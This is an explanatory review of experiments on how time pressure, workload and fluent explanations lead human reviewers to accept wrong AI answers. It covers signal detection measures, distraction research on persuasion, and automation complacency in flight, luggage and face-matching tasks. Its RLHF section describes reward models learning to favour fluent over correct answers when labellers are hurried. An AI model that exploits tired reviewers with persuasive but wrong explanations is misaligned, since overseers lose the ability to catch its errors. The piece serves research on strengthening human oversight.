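# Time Pressure, Workload and Human Acceptance of Wrong AI Explanations

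## How acceptance of wrong answers is measured, and what counts as load

Human review is a common safeguard on artificial intelligence (AI). A person, whom researchers call an overseer, reviewer or evaluator, reads a system's output and accepts, rejects or corrects it. Reviewers often work under time pressure or through a long queue, and current language models usually supply a fluent argument along with the answer. This raises the questions of whether hurried or overloaded reviewers accept wrong answers more often, and whether a persuasive explanation makes that worse.

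A reviewer might check 200 AI answers in a working day. Twenty are wrong, but the reviewer doesn't know which, and every answer comes with a confident paragraph supporting it. That paragraph is an explanation, which here means any text or other material an AI gives to support its answer, whether or not it describes how the system actually reached that answer.

### Three kinds of load

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its surroundings place on attention and working memory. It can come from time pressure, which is a limit short enough to change how people work, such as ten seconds per answer. It can also come from a second task, such as handling a support line while reviewing answers, or from review volume, which is the number of items one person must judge in a session or a day. If the volume is high, a reviewer might be tired by the 180th answer even without a time limit.

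A deadline ends the check before the reviewer has finished it. A second task doesn't reduce the time available, but it takes up working memory that the reviewer needs to compare a claim with its source. A long queue tires reviewers, and after a hundred answers that were nearly all fine, they also have some reason to expect that the next one will be fine.

There is evidence for treating different kinds of load as one thing. In *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making*, Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2017) had 120 people solve short problems under five conditions. In the baseline, they had 21 seconds per problem. In three others, they also had to remember an eight-digit number, remember a pattern of dots, or listen for repeats in a stream of spoken letters. In the last, they had only 3 to 5 seconds. People did worse at arithmetic and pattern recognition under every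 manipulation, though only slightly worse with the dots, and those hurt most by one manipulation were generally hurt most by the others.

But the time limit had the largest harmful effect. It also stopped many people from solving patterns that the experimenters had made trivial on purpose, so part of its effect was probably that people ran out of time. The experiment had no long queue, and participants did not judge advice.

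In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists three conditions under which people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors: the aid is usually right, they have several tasks at once, or they are at the end of a shift. A deadline can also act in more than one way. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people first judged alone and then saw the AI's recommendation. Less time to study the problem did not consistently raise their reliance on the AI, and less time to revise after the recommendation usually lowered it.

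### The false acceptance rate

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that a person accepts. If a reviewer accepts 6 of 20 wrong answers, the rate is 30%. Some studies call it the false positive rate, and many call it overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance partly as accepting incorrect outputs.

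Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the rate at which people accept wrong answers. Suppose the reviewer checks 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones on a calm day, and accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That makes 162 correct acceptances and 14 correct rejections, or 88% accuracy. Someone who accepts all 200 answers unread scores 90%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people in experiments can likewise perform well by merely complying with an accurate system. Appropriate reliance requires them to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

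A person who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that simple agreement with the AI doesn't distinguish this from being misled by it. Some experimenters therefore collect an answer before showing the advice and count how often people switch. Others can compare the rate with that of a group working unaided. A long answer from a language model can also be partly right, which an accept-or-reject button cannot record. Measuring the rate also requires knowing which answers are wrong. Experimenters arrange this in advance, and workplaces can use seeded audits, in which a manager plants known errors in the queue.

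### Discrimination and threshold

A false acceptance rate can rise because reviewers get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they become more willing to accept answers in general. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each answer gives the reviewer some impression of soundness, and that right answers seem sounder on average, though the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, or criterion, is how sound an answer must seem for the reviewer to accept it. A reviewer with a low threshold accepts answers despite a lot of doubt. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for analysing human oversight in these terms.

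Let H be the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, and let Z convert a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For the calm reviewer, Z(0.90) is 1.28 and Z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.8. A more negative c means the reviewer accepts answers more readily. Papers that count rejections instead get the same d′ but the opposite sign for c. Suppose load raises the false acceptance rate to 44%, so the reviewer accepts about 9 wrong answers a day. The table shows two ways this could happen.

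| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy over the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.38 | 88% |
| Under load, lower threshold | 95% | 44% | 1.8 | −0.75 | 91% |
| Under load, poorer discrimination | 80% | 44% | 1.0 | −0.35 | 78% |

With the lower threshold, the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before but accepts more of both. Overall accuracy rises because most answers are right. The remedy is to raise the threshold again, for instance by making answers easier to reject or by giving missed errors more weight.

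That remedy would work badly for the reviewer whose discrimination has dropped. This reviewer would have to reject about 58 right answers a day, compared with 18 for the calm reviewer, to get back to a 30% false acceptance rate at a d′ of 1.0. More time, fewer items, or evidence that is easier to check would help.

A lower threshold can be the right choice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. With 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and both kinds of mistake equally bad, the reviewer should reject only when the signs of trouble are nine times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. The calm reviewer rejects when they are about twice as likely, which is the best policy if accepting a wrong answer is roughly four and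 a half times as bad as rejecting a right one. Similarly, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) concludes that accepting advice more readily improves people's decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can hurt when they are more accurate.

Experiments have found changes of both kinds. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 people to judge 32 news headlines, half of them false. A six-second limit lowered d′ from 1.44 to 1.17 and left the threshold roughly unchanged. The pressure was mild, since people in an untimed pilot took a median of 6.9 seconds. Accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 69.6%.

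*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments in which people watch for rare targets and miss more of them as time passes. Observers often become more reluctant to report a target, which is a threshold shift. Researchers still dispute how much the ability to tell targets from non-targets also declines. If the target is a wrong answer, reluctance to report means accepting answers more readily. However, the tasks mostly involve detecting faint flashes or odd tones, which is quite different from reading an argument.

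Explanations and recommendations can move thresholds too. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme ran through a set of 16 words, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people working unaided. The estimated shift was 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for one with an explanation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, so an analysis of accuracy alone would have found nothing. (The threshold in question was for seeing a theme, so this is not a false acceptance rate for AI answers.)

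The shift can also go the other way, toward rejecting correct recommendations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models as the reviewers and gave them increasingly detailed accounts of the checks behind a recommendation. The models still caught nearly all the planted errors, but the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. People may not react the same way.

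Estimates of d′ and c need care when errors are few. A reviewer who accepts none of five wrong answers has an observed rate of zero, which makes Z infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, giving 0.5/6, or about 8%. *Beyond detection rate* points out that when people almost never raise false alarms, a threshold shift can barely change the false-alarm rate, so it looks just like a loss of discrimination.

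### Two effects or an interaction

Three claims are easy to confuse: that load makes people less accurate, that explanations make people accept more wrong answers, and that load strengthens the effect of explanations. Testing the third requires a two-by-two design, in which people work with or without explanations and with or without load. Here are invented false acceptance rates for such an experiment.

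| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No load | 40% | 50% |
| Load | 50% | 60% if the effects only add up; 70% if they interact |

Explanations add 10 points without load. If they also add 10 points under load, the bottom right cell is 60%. Hurried reviewers with explanations then do worst, but only because the two separate effects add together. If the cell is 70%, explanations add 20 points under load, and the extra 10 points are the interaction. An experiment that gives everyone explanations can test only the effect of load. One that compares only the top left and bottom right cells cannot show whether load, explanations or their interaction caused the difference.

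Whether load strengthens or weakens the effect of an explanation is also an open question. Dual-process accounts of persuasion, in which busy readers weigh arguments less and surface cues more, suggest that load should make a fluent but wrong explanation more persuasive. But hurried readers may skip the explanation, which would reduce its effect. Some explanations also help people catch errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes maze experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong routes when a highlighted path showed the AI's solution running through a wall. Turn-by-turn directions, which were as hard to check as the maze itself, made no difference. Load could plausibly remove the benefit of explanations like the highlighted path without changing the effect of explanations like the directions.

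The choice of scale also affects whether explanations and load appear to interact. Suppose explanations shift the threshold by the same amount with and without load. If that shift raises false acceptance from 5% to 10% among reviewers without load, it raises it from 20% to about 32% among reviewers under load. The effect of explanations is then larger under load when measured in percentage points, but the same when measured in threshold units.

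In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) found an interaction between time pressure and whether the news was true. They sent headlines to 110 people's phones for two weeks. A seven-second reading limit raised the believability of false news by 0.22 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly change that of true news, so people became worse at telling the two apart. Testing whether explanations make this worse would add a third factor.

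### Why a null result on the interaction says little

A single day's work is too little to estimate a reviewer's false acceptance rate precisely. With 20 wrong answers and a true rate of 30%, a reviewer will accept about 6, give or take 2, so one bad day can look like a rate of 44%. Experiments pool many people, but they need more data than one might guess.

Assume independent judgements, a 5% significance test and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Telling a false acceptance rate of 40% from one of 50% then takes

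(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

wrong items in each of two conditions. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so four noisy rates enter the sum where previously there were two. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 770 wrong items in each of four conditions, a total of 3,080 against 770.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, also finds that studies testing whether an effect goes away need twice the sample in each condition. It calculates that with the original number per condition, power falls from 80% to 51%. An experiment with 385 wrong items in each of four conditions would therefore miss a real 10-point interaction about half the time. Even if the estimated interaction were exactly zero, the 95% interval would run from about −10 to +10 points. In the invented example, that range runs from load eliminating the effect of explanations to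 load doubling it.

Smaller interactions require much more data. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives that figure for an interaction half the size of the main effect. For a 5-point interaction, that means over 12,000 wrong items in total. A study with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for such an interaction, and significant estimates exaggerate its size more than threefold on average. The factor of 16 depends on the assumed sizes, and an interaction twice as large as the main effect requires no extra data. Testing explanations separately with and without load does not solve the problem because, as Data Colada notes, one significant effect and one non-significant effect do not establish a difference between them.

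Real experiments also usually violate the independence assumption, because one person judges many items. With 20 wrong items per person and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements, the standard correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 2.9 when different people serve in each condition. Having the same people work in all four conditions offsets some of this increase. In a neighbouring field, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that a common design for human ratings of language systems, with three workers and 100 items, is typically underpowered unless the effect is at least a fifth of the whole scale.

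Experimenters can reduce the number of judgements they need by making the AI wrong more often. Collecting 770 wrong items takes 7,700 judgements per condition at a 10% error rate, but 1,540 at 50%. However, people adjust to how common errors are. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment that varied the share of targets from 2% to 36%. Observers reported more targets, and raised more false alarms, as targets became more frequent. A false acceptance rate measured in a laboratory where errors are common may therefore understate the rate in a queue where errors are rare.

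### When the judgements train the model

Some reviewers' mistakes also shape later answers, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

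The measurement starts with preference labels, each of which records which of two responses a person judged better. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the usual formulation. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when response 1 scores one point higher.

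The formula does not include whether a label was correct. Random errors largely cancel out over many labels, but errors that hurried labellers share do not. If labellers pick the more fluent of two answers because they have no time to check either, the reward model learns to give fluent answers higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which according to Lambert also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Preference labels matter most where answers cannot be checked automatically.

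## Distraction experiments on persuasion and belief

In 1964 Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played fraternity members a speech attacking fraternities, and found that it could change more minds when the audience watched an unrelated, amusing film at the same time. The film may have kept people from arguing back in their heads. Another possible explanation is that listening through a distraction took effort, which people justified by deciding that the speech was worth hearing.

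### Strong and weak arguments

Petty, Wells and Brock separated these two explanations in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to a message in favour of raising tuition at their university by 20%. As they listened, they had to note where an X appeared on a screen, which happened 0, 4, 12 or 20 times a minute. Some students heard arguments that were easy to rebut, and others heard ones that were hard to rebut.

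As distraction increased, students agreed more with the weak version and less with the strong one. This is the pattern to expect if distraction disrupts thought. An attentive listener thinks mostly of objections to a weak argument, so distraction should increase agreement. The same listener thinks mostly of reasons to agree with a strong argument, so distraction should reduce agreement. If people were instead justifying their effort, distraction should have made both versions more persuasive.

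If right AI answers come with strong arguments and wrong ones with weak arguments, the same effect would make a distracted reviewer accept fewer right answers and more wrong ones. This would be a loss of discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas general gullibility, or a lower threshold for accepting answers, would raise acceptance of both.

However, experimenters in this research usually choose their arguments by asking other people to list the thoughts that each one provokes. They call an argument "strong" if those thoughts are mostly favourable, whether or not the argument is sound. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) instead applies independent tests of argument quality to such messages, and raises the possibility that some weak arguments are weak because they don't connect with the claim they are meant to support.

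If an AI's wrong answer comes with an argument that the reviewer couldn't fault even given an hour, the argument is strong in Petty's sense, and distraction should make the reviewer slightly less likely to accept it. Distraction should raise false acceptance only when the reviewer would have noticed the flaw with full attention. The same second task could therefore do a lot of harm to an expert's review and very little to a novice's, because the novice would have missed the error anyway.

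### What busy people rely on

Two theories grew out of this work. In Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, how carefully people think about a message depends on their motivation, such as whether the outcome affects them, and their ability, which includes knowledge, time and freedom from distraction. People who think carefully take the central route. They compare the arguments with what they know, and their own reactions to the arguments determine whether they agree. People who can't or won't think carefully take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or confidence, or the number of arguments.

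In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo showed the effect of one such cue, the number of arguments, by giving students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students whom the exam would not affect agreed more when they saw nine arguments, even if the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam agreed more with nine strong arguments than with three, but less with nine weak ones. Although the experiment varied motivation rather than load, the model predicts a similar pattern for people who care but are too busy to think. If so, a long AI explanation could persuade them by its length alone.

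Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes similar predictions, but its shortcuts are learned rules, such as "experts are usually right" or "long messages have a lot behind them". In this model, people stop thinking once they feel confident enough for the purpose at hand. A reviewer who trusts an AI system may reach that point after one sentence, even without a deadline. People can also use shortcuts and think carefully at the same time under this model. A trusted source can lead them to read an ambiguous argument charitably, so careful reading doesn't remove the source's influence.

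The main prediction of the elaboration likelihood model is that argument quality matters more when people think more. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed this, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. This is better support than a single experiment from 1976 could give. But many experiments in this literature vary how much people care about the topic, so the pooled result is only indirect evidence about distraction, and we can't infer from it how large the effect would be for someone checking code or medical summaries.

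Critics also find the model hard to falsify. Simply Psychology notes that the same feature can serve as a cue, an argument or a source of bias, depending on how much a person thinks. A supporter can therefore call the detail in an AI explanation a cue if it persuades busy reviewers and evidence if it persuades careful ones. A rival theory, the unimodel, replaces the two routes with one process that handles both easy and hard information. Busy people would then use whatever is easiest to process, which could be a good argument if it is short and clear. This prediction is more hopeful for AI review, because designers could help hurried reviewers by making the relevant evidence easy to read.

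### Does belief come before doubt?

All of this assumes that people can consider a claim before deciding whether to believe it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) questioned that assumption in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*. They attributed to Descartes the view that people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it, and to Spinoza the view that understanding a statement already includes accepting it, so that rejecting it takes an extra step. Both views predict the same conclusions when people have enough time. If something interrupts them, the Spinozan view predicts that they will mistake false statements for true ones but not the reverse.

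In the first experiment, 35 students read 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly definitions of Hopi words. The words were nonsense, so the students had no prior knowledge of them. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they said whether each definition had been true or false, or chose "no information" or "never seen".

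In the second experiment, students saw 16 smiling men instead of sentences, and each smile was labelled as sincere or insincere. The interruption was harder because the students had to decide whether a tone was high or low. The table gives the results, with rough values of d′ and the threshold c calculated from the group percentages.

| Experiment | Interrupted? | True items judged true | False items judged true | d′ | c |
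|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word definitions | No | 55% | 21% | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Word definitions | Yes | 58% | 33% | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Smiling faces | No | 60% | 35% | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Smiling faces | Yes | 65% | 65% | 0.0 | −0.39 |

Interrupted students judged 65% of the sincere smiles and 65% of the insincere ones to be sincere, so they could not tell the two apart and leaned towards "true". In the persuasion studies, by contrast, distraction increased agreement with weak arguments but reduced agreement with good ones. In signal detection terms, the interrupted students' discrimination fell, and so did their threshold for answering "true". Their accuracy on true items therefore stayed about the same, and the added errors were on false items.

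Gilbert and colleagues knew that guessing could produce such a pattern, but they argued against this explanation for the word experiment. Students mistakenly judged 8% of the definitions they had never seen to be false and only 3% to be true, so they didn't seem to guess "true" by default. They also answered no more slowly on interrupted items, though they might have if they had been unsure. In the face experiment, students who learned that a smile was insincere before they saw it made the same mistake as those who learned it afterwards.

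In a third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. They then speed-read some sentences about glarks and judged the same sentences about ten seconds later. Merely reading a false sentence made them more likely to call it true.

The first two experiments produced little data. Each student judged only two interrupted false items per experiment, which gave about 70 judgements of definitions and 36 of faces. The rise from 21% to 33% was just short of significance at the usual 5% level, but the interaction for correct answers was significant.

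### Prison sentences from false crime reports

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then studied decisions instead of memory in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports aloud as the text crawled across a screen. True statements were in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report and milder in the other. Half of the participants also watched for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers whenever a false statement appeared. All participants then recommended prison terms, with a maximum of 20 years.

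Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* gives the average sentences:

| | False statements made the crime worse | False statements excused the crime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |
| Watching for digits | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |

Everyone read misleading text, and it influenced the busy readers about five times as much as the others. The same kind of interaction, between workload and misleading text, matters when people review AI output. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the digit task with time pressure and asked how much people liked a college student. Hurried readers also relied more on information they knew to be false.

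The colour of the text marked the errors, though, so these participants never had to find them. Someone reviewing an AI answer usually has no such label. The participants were most like a reviewer who has noticed a mistake in the second paragraph, or seen an automatic warning about it, and must remember it while reading the next five.

### Failed replications and limits

Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the crime-report experiment twice and did not find the effect of load on sentencing. In the first version, 74 students heard the reports in French, with one speaker for the true statements and another for the false ones. Half of them also counted forms of the verb *avoir*. False statements changed the severity of their judgements by 0.48 standard deviations under load and 0.57 without it. The second version, with 43 students, used crawling coloured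 text, as the original had, and the changes were 1.35 under load and 1.00 without it. The effect of false statements did not differ significantly with load in either version.

The false statements influenced participants whether or not they were under load. Both groups also misremembered false statements as true more often than true statements as false. Load worsened memory for true, false and new statements alike.

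These experiments do not rule out some effect of load. The second had only 43 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate interaction, and its estimate was in the same direction as Gilbert's. Its participants under load also answered only 18% of the digit trials correctly, so many of them may have mostly ignored the digit task. Both problems were less serious in the first experiment, which had more participants, who detected over 70% of the verb forms. There, the influence of the false statements was if anything slightly smaller under load. An effect as large as the one in 1993 should have shown up in that experiment.

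Pantazi and colleagues also found that the bias towards truth was weaker when the statements came as a list than when they formed a story. AI explanations usually read more like stories. If the finding applies to them, a false claim may be harder to disregard when it is one step in a connected argument, even for a reviewer with no other task.

Other critics examined whether the kind of statement mattered. If "A twyrin is a doctor" is false, a twyrin could still be almost anything, so there is nothing to remember except the sentence and its label. In *Believe It or Not* (2005), Hasson, Simmons and Todorov showed 20 students faces with statements such as "this person owns a television", which is informative if false because not owning a television suggests someone unusual. Interrupting the students made no difference to how well they remembered that such statements were false. For statements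 that were uninformative if false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work", they reproduced Gilbert's result.

A reviewer will meet both kinds of false statement. If "all the tests passed" is false, then a test failed or never ran, which is easy to remember. But learning that "the contract ends on 14 March" is false doesn't tell the reviewer the right date, so a busy reader has only the wrong one to recall.

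In their second experiment, Hasson and colleagues tested belief more directly. Sixteen students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then decided whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. They were faster when they already knew the statement was true than when they didn't yet know whether it was. If people automatically believed what they read, they should have been equally fast in both cases. A defender of Spinoza could reply that people still believe an unconfirmed statement, but that the belief brings related words to mind less strongly. Mandelbaum (2014) defends the Spinozan view at length, against the intuition that a person who expects to hear a list of falsehoods wouldn't automatically believe them.

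Prior knowledge also affects whether distracted people accept false claims. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann pointed out that most of the evidence for Gilbert's model came from invented facts, which nobody could know anything about. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* explains that people with strong background knowledge can quickly reject a claim such as "soft soap is edible" even while distracted. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* reviews evidence that people often reject information spontaneously. Busy experts should therefore still catch an error that contradicts something they know well, but they would be more likely to miss one they had to look up.

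The form of the question can also make undecided people appear to believe a statement. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found that people showed the usual bias towards "true" when they had to choose between true and false, but not when they could say they were undecided. Gilbert's face experiment forced such a choice. His word experiment didn't quite, because students could answer "no information", so this objection can't explain all of his results. But it applies directly to review tools that offer only "accept" and "reject", where some acceptances under time pressure may come from people who haven't made up their minds.

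According to the Psychonomic Society, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder suspected that guessing had distorted the earlier results despite Gilbert's checks, so they used a statistical model that estimates memory and guessing separately. With trivia statements, load harmed memory for both "true" and "false" labels. With nonsense statements like Gilbert's, it harmed memory only for "true" labels, the opposite of what the Spinozan view predicts.

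*Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* (Ford and Nadarevic, 2025) starts from a finding by Vorms and colleagues that people identify plausible statements correctly more often when the statements are true than when they are false. Wrong answers from a good language model are mostly plausible, so reviewers may forget corrections more easily than confirmations, or may simply guess that a plausible claim was true.

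The claim that everyone believes every statement before doubting it looks doubtful given this evidence. A narrower claim has more support, that people who are interrupted sometimes lose track of the fact that a statement is false, mostly when they know nothing about the subject and the correction offers no alternative.

### Headlines under load and a deadline

In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), Bago, Rand and Pennycook asked 1,635 participants to judge whether real political headlines, shown without labels, were accurate. In the main condition, people judged each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds and had to hold a pattern of dots in memory. Then they saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. A separate group answered only once, with no time limit, so the researchers could check whether any change was merely an effect of answering twice.

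People believed false headlines more in their hurried answers than in their later ones, and more than the untimed group did. Their belief in true headlines didn't change in the same way. The researchers also found that the gap in belief between headlines that favoured a participant's side and those that didn't stayed about the same with deliberation. It should have grown if thinking makes people better at rationalising whatever suits their politics.

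The asymmetry resembles Gilbert's, and Shevchenko and colleagues found it again with their reading limit on phones. Sultan and colleagues found instead that a time limit reduced discrimination and left the threshold roughly unchanged, which is closer to the crossed pattern. All three studies found that hurried people are worse at telling true news from false. The results differ on whether haste reduces accuracy only on false items, which determines whether it would also make an overseer reject more good answers.

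Bago, Rand and Pennycook imposed the deadline and the memory task together, so their results can't show which one made people accept more false headlines. The headlines also came without supporting arguments, so the experiment is good evidence that load makes people accept more false claims, but not that it makes them more likely to be persuaded by arguments for those claims.

### AI-written arguments

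Few experiments, even in 2025 and 2026, have varied cognitive load while people read AI-written arguments. The 1976 design would be easy to adapt. Experimenters could pair right and wrong answers with AI-written arguments whose flaws are either visible to or hidden from an attentive reader, add a condition with no argument, and give half the participants a second task. Load should then raise acceptance of wrong answers when the argument's flaws are visible, and could slightly lower it when they are hidden. An experiment that averaged over both kinds of argument might find no effect, even if load had a large effect on each.

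## Machine advice under time pressure and workload: luggage, flight and clinical tasks

Pilots, baggage screeners and doctors used automated advice long before chatbots existed. In experiments on these jobs, the advice is usually a warning light, a percentage or a label such as "match", with little or no argument. If people follow this advice more when they are busy, a fluent explanation can't be the reason.

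Researchers divide errors in using such advice into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong warning or recommendation. For example, a reviewer using an AI code checker makes an omission error by passing a bug that the checker did not flag, and a commission error by deleting working code that it flagged by mistake. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that people make both kinds of error with imperfect decision aids, that experts are affected as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias.

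### Watching a machine while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. A program monitored the aircraft's systems, and people had to catch the malfunctions it missed. They did this very efficiently when it was their only task. When they also had to steer and manage the fuel, people whose program's reliability stayed constant were catching far fewer of its misses after about 20 minutes than people whose program's reliability varied.

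*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the multi-task version in more detail. Twenty-four adults steered with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while a program monitored four gauges that malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. For some people the program always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions, for others it always caught 9, and for the rest it alternated between the two. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to press a key. After 40 minutes, people with the alternating program were catching over 80% of its misses. Detection stayed low among people with a constant program, with no significant difference between those whose program missed two malfunctions every ten minutes and those whose program missed seven. For the last 20 minutes the program stopped working. People used to a constant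 program improved, but they still caught fewer malfunctions than those used to the alternating one.

All the participants had detected malfunctions well during practice, when they did all three tasks without automation, so workload alone did not cause the drop. It took workload and automation together, along with a steady record that gave people no reason to keep looking. This is fairly good evidence that the two interact, though the practice lasted only ten minutes and the single-task result came from a separate experiment.

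Some of the "complacency" may have been people roughly following instructions. The experimenters told them that the program would now handle the monitoring and that they should focus on steering and fuel, while still catching anything it missed. A reviewer whose manager says that the AI handles the routine checks is in much the same position.

### When following the machine helps

Deadlines have had more mixed effects. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not.

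The same change in behaviour can produce both results. In an invented example, each image either contains a target or doesn't, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

| Searcher | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Accuracy if the aid is right 95% of the time | Accuracy if the aid is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 85% | 40% | 84% | 75% |
| Hurried | 97% | 80% | 93% | 66% |

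The false acceptance rate doubles in both cases, but accuracy rises with the better aid and falls with the worse one.

Something like this seems to have happened in an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller, as described in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013). People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people complied with it and did at least as well as the aid. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and the deadline helped less when the targets were easy. This makes sense because people can find easy targets themselves even in a hurry, so they gain little by deferring to the aid.

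The habit of deferring to an aid can also outlast the time pressure that produced it. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students worked with a 95% reliable aid in two sessions. Those who were under time pressure in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid, and did just as well. Complying was a good policy with such a reliable aid. But if reviewers learn to defer during a busy month and keep doing so afterwards, comparing their busy and quiet days would understate the busy month's effect. They would also be poorly prepared for a new batch of work on which the AI is less accurate.

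### Advice before or after the person's own look

Luggage screening gave less encouraging results. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images. Each person had either five or ten seconds per image and worked half the time with an aid that was right 85% of the time. The aid showed a red or green circle for half a second before the image appeared. People had to uncover the image piece by piece with the mouse, so the experimenters could measure how much of it each person searched.

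People with five seconds detected fewer weapons. They also uncovered less of the image when it contained no weapon, which is when a full search takes longest. Performance was worse with the aid than without it. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to the aid being only moderately reliable, since advice can't add much if it is no better than the person's own judgement.

Two other luggage-screening experiments suggest that the order of events is a further reason. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, those with an aid saw its advice before inspecting the image, and the shorter limit hurt performance about equally with and without an aid. In the second, they inspected the image, then saw the advice, and then decided, and the shorter limit hurt only people working alone. Time pressure did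 not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

The order may matter because someone who sees a green circle first still has to search the bag afterwards. They may then override good advice because of a hurried, incomplete search, or stop searching early because of the advice. Someone who searches first already knows how sure they are when the advice arrives, so they can ignore it if they clearly saw a gun and rely on it if they ran out of time. This explanation fits the results, but the order differed between two separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed.

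A recent face-matching experiment also let people look before they saw the machine's advice, and it had the same result. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People judged whether the two photos showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the experimenters told people so. Its verdicts improved accuracy at every time limit, most at the shorter ones. As in luggage screening, people using the system were still less accurate on average than the system alone.

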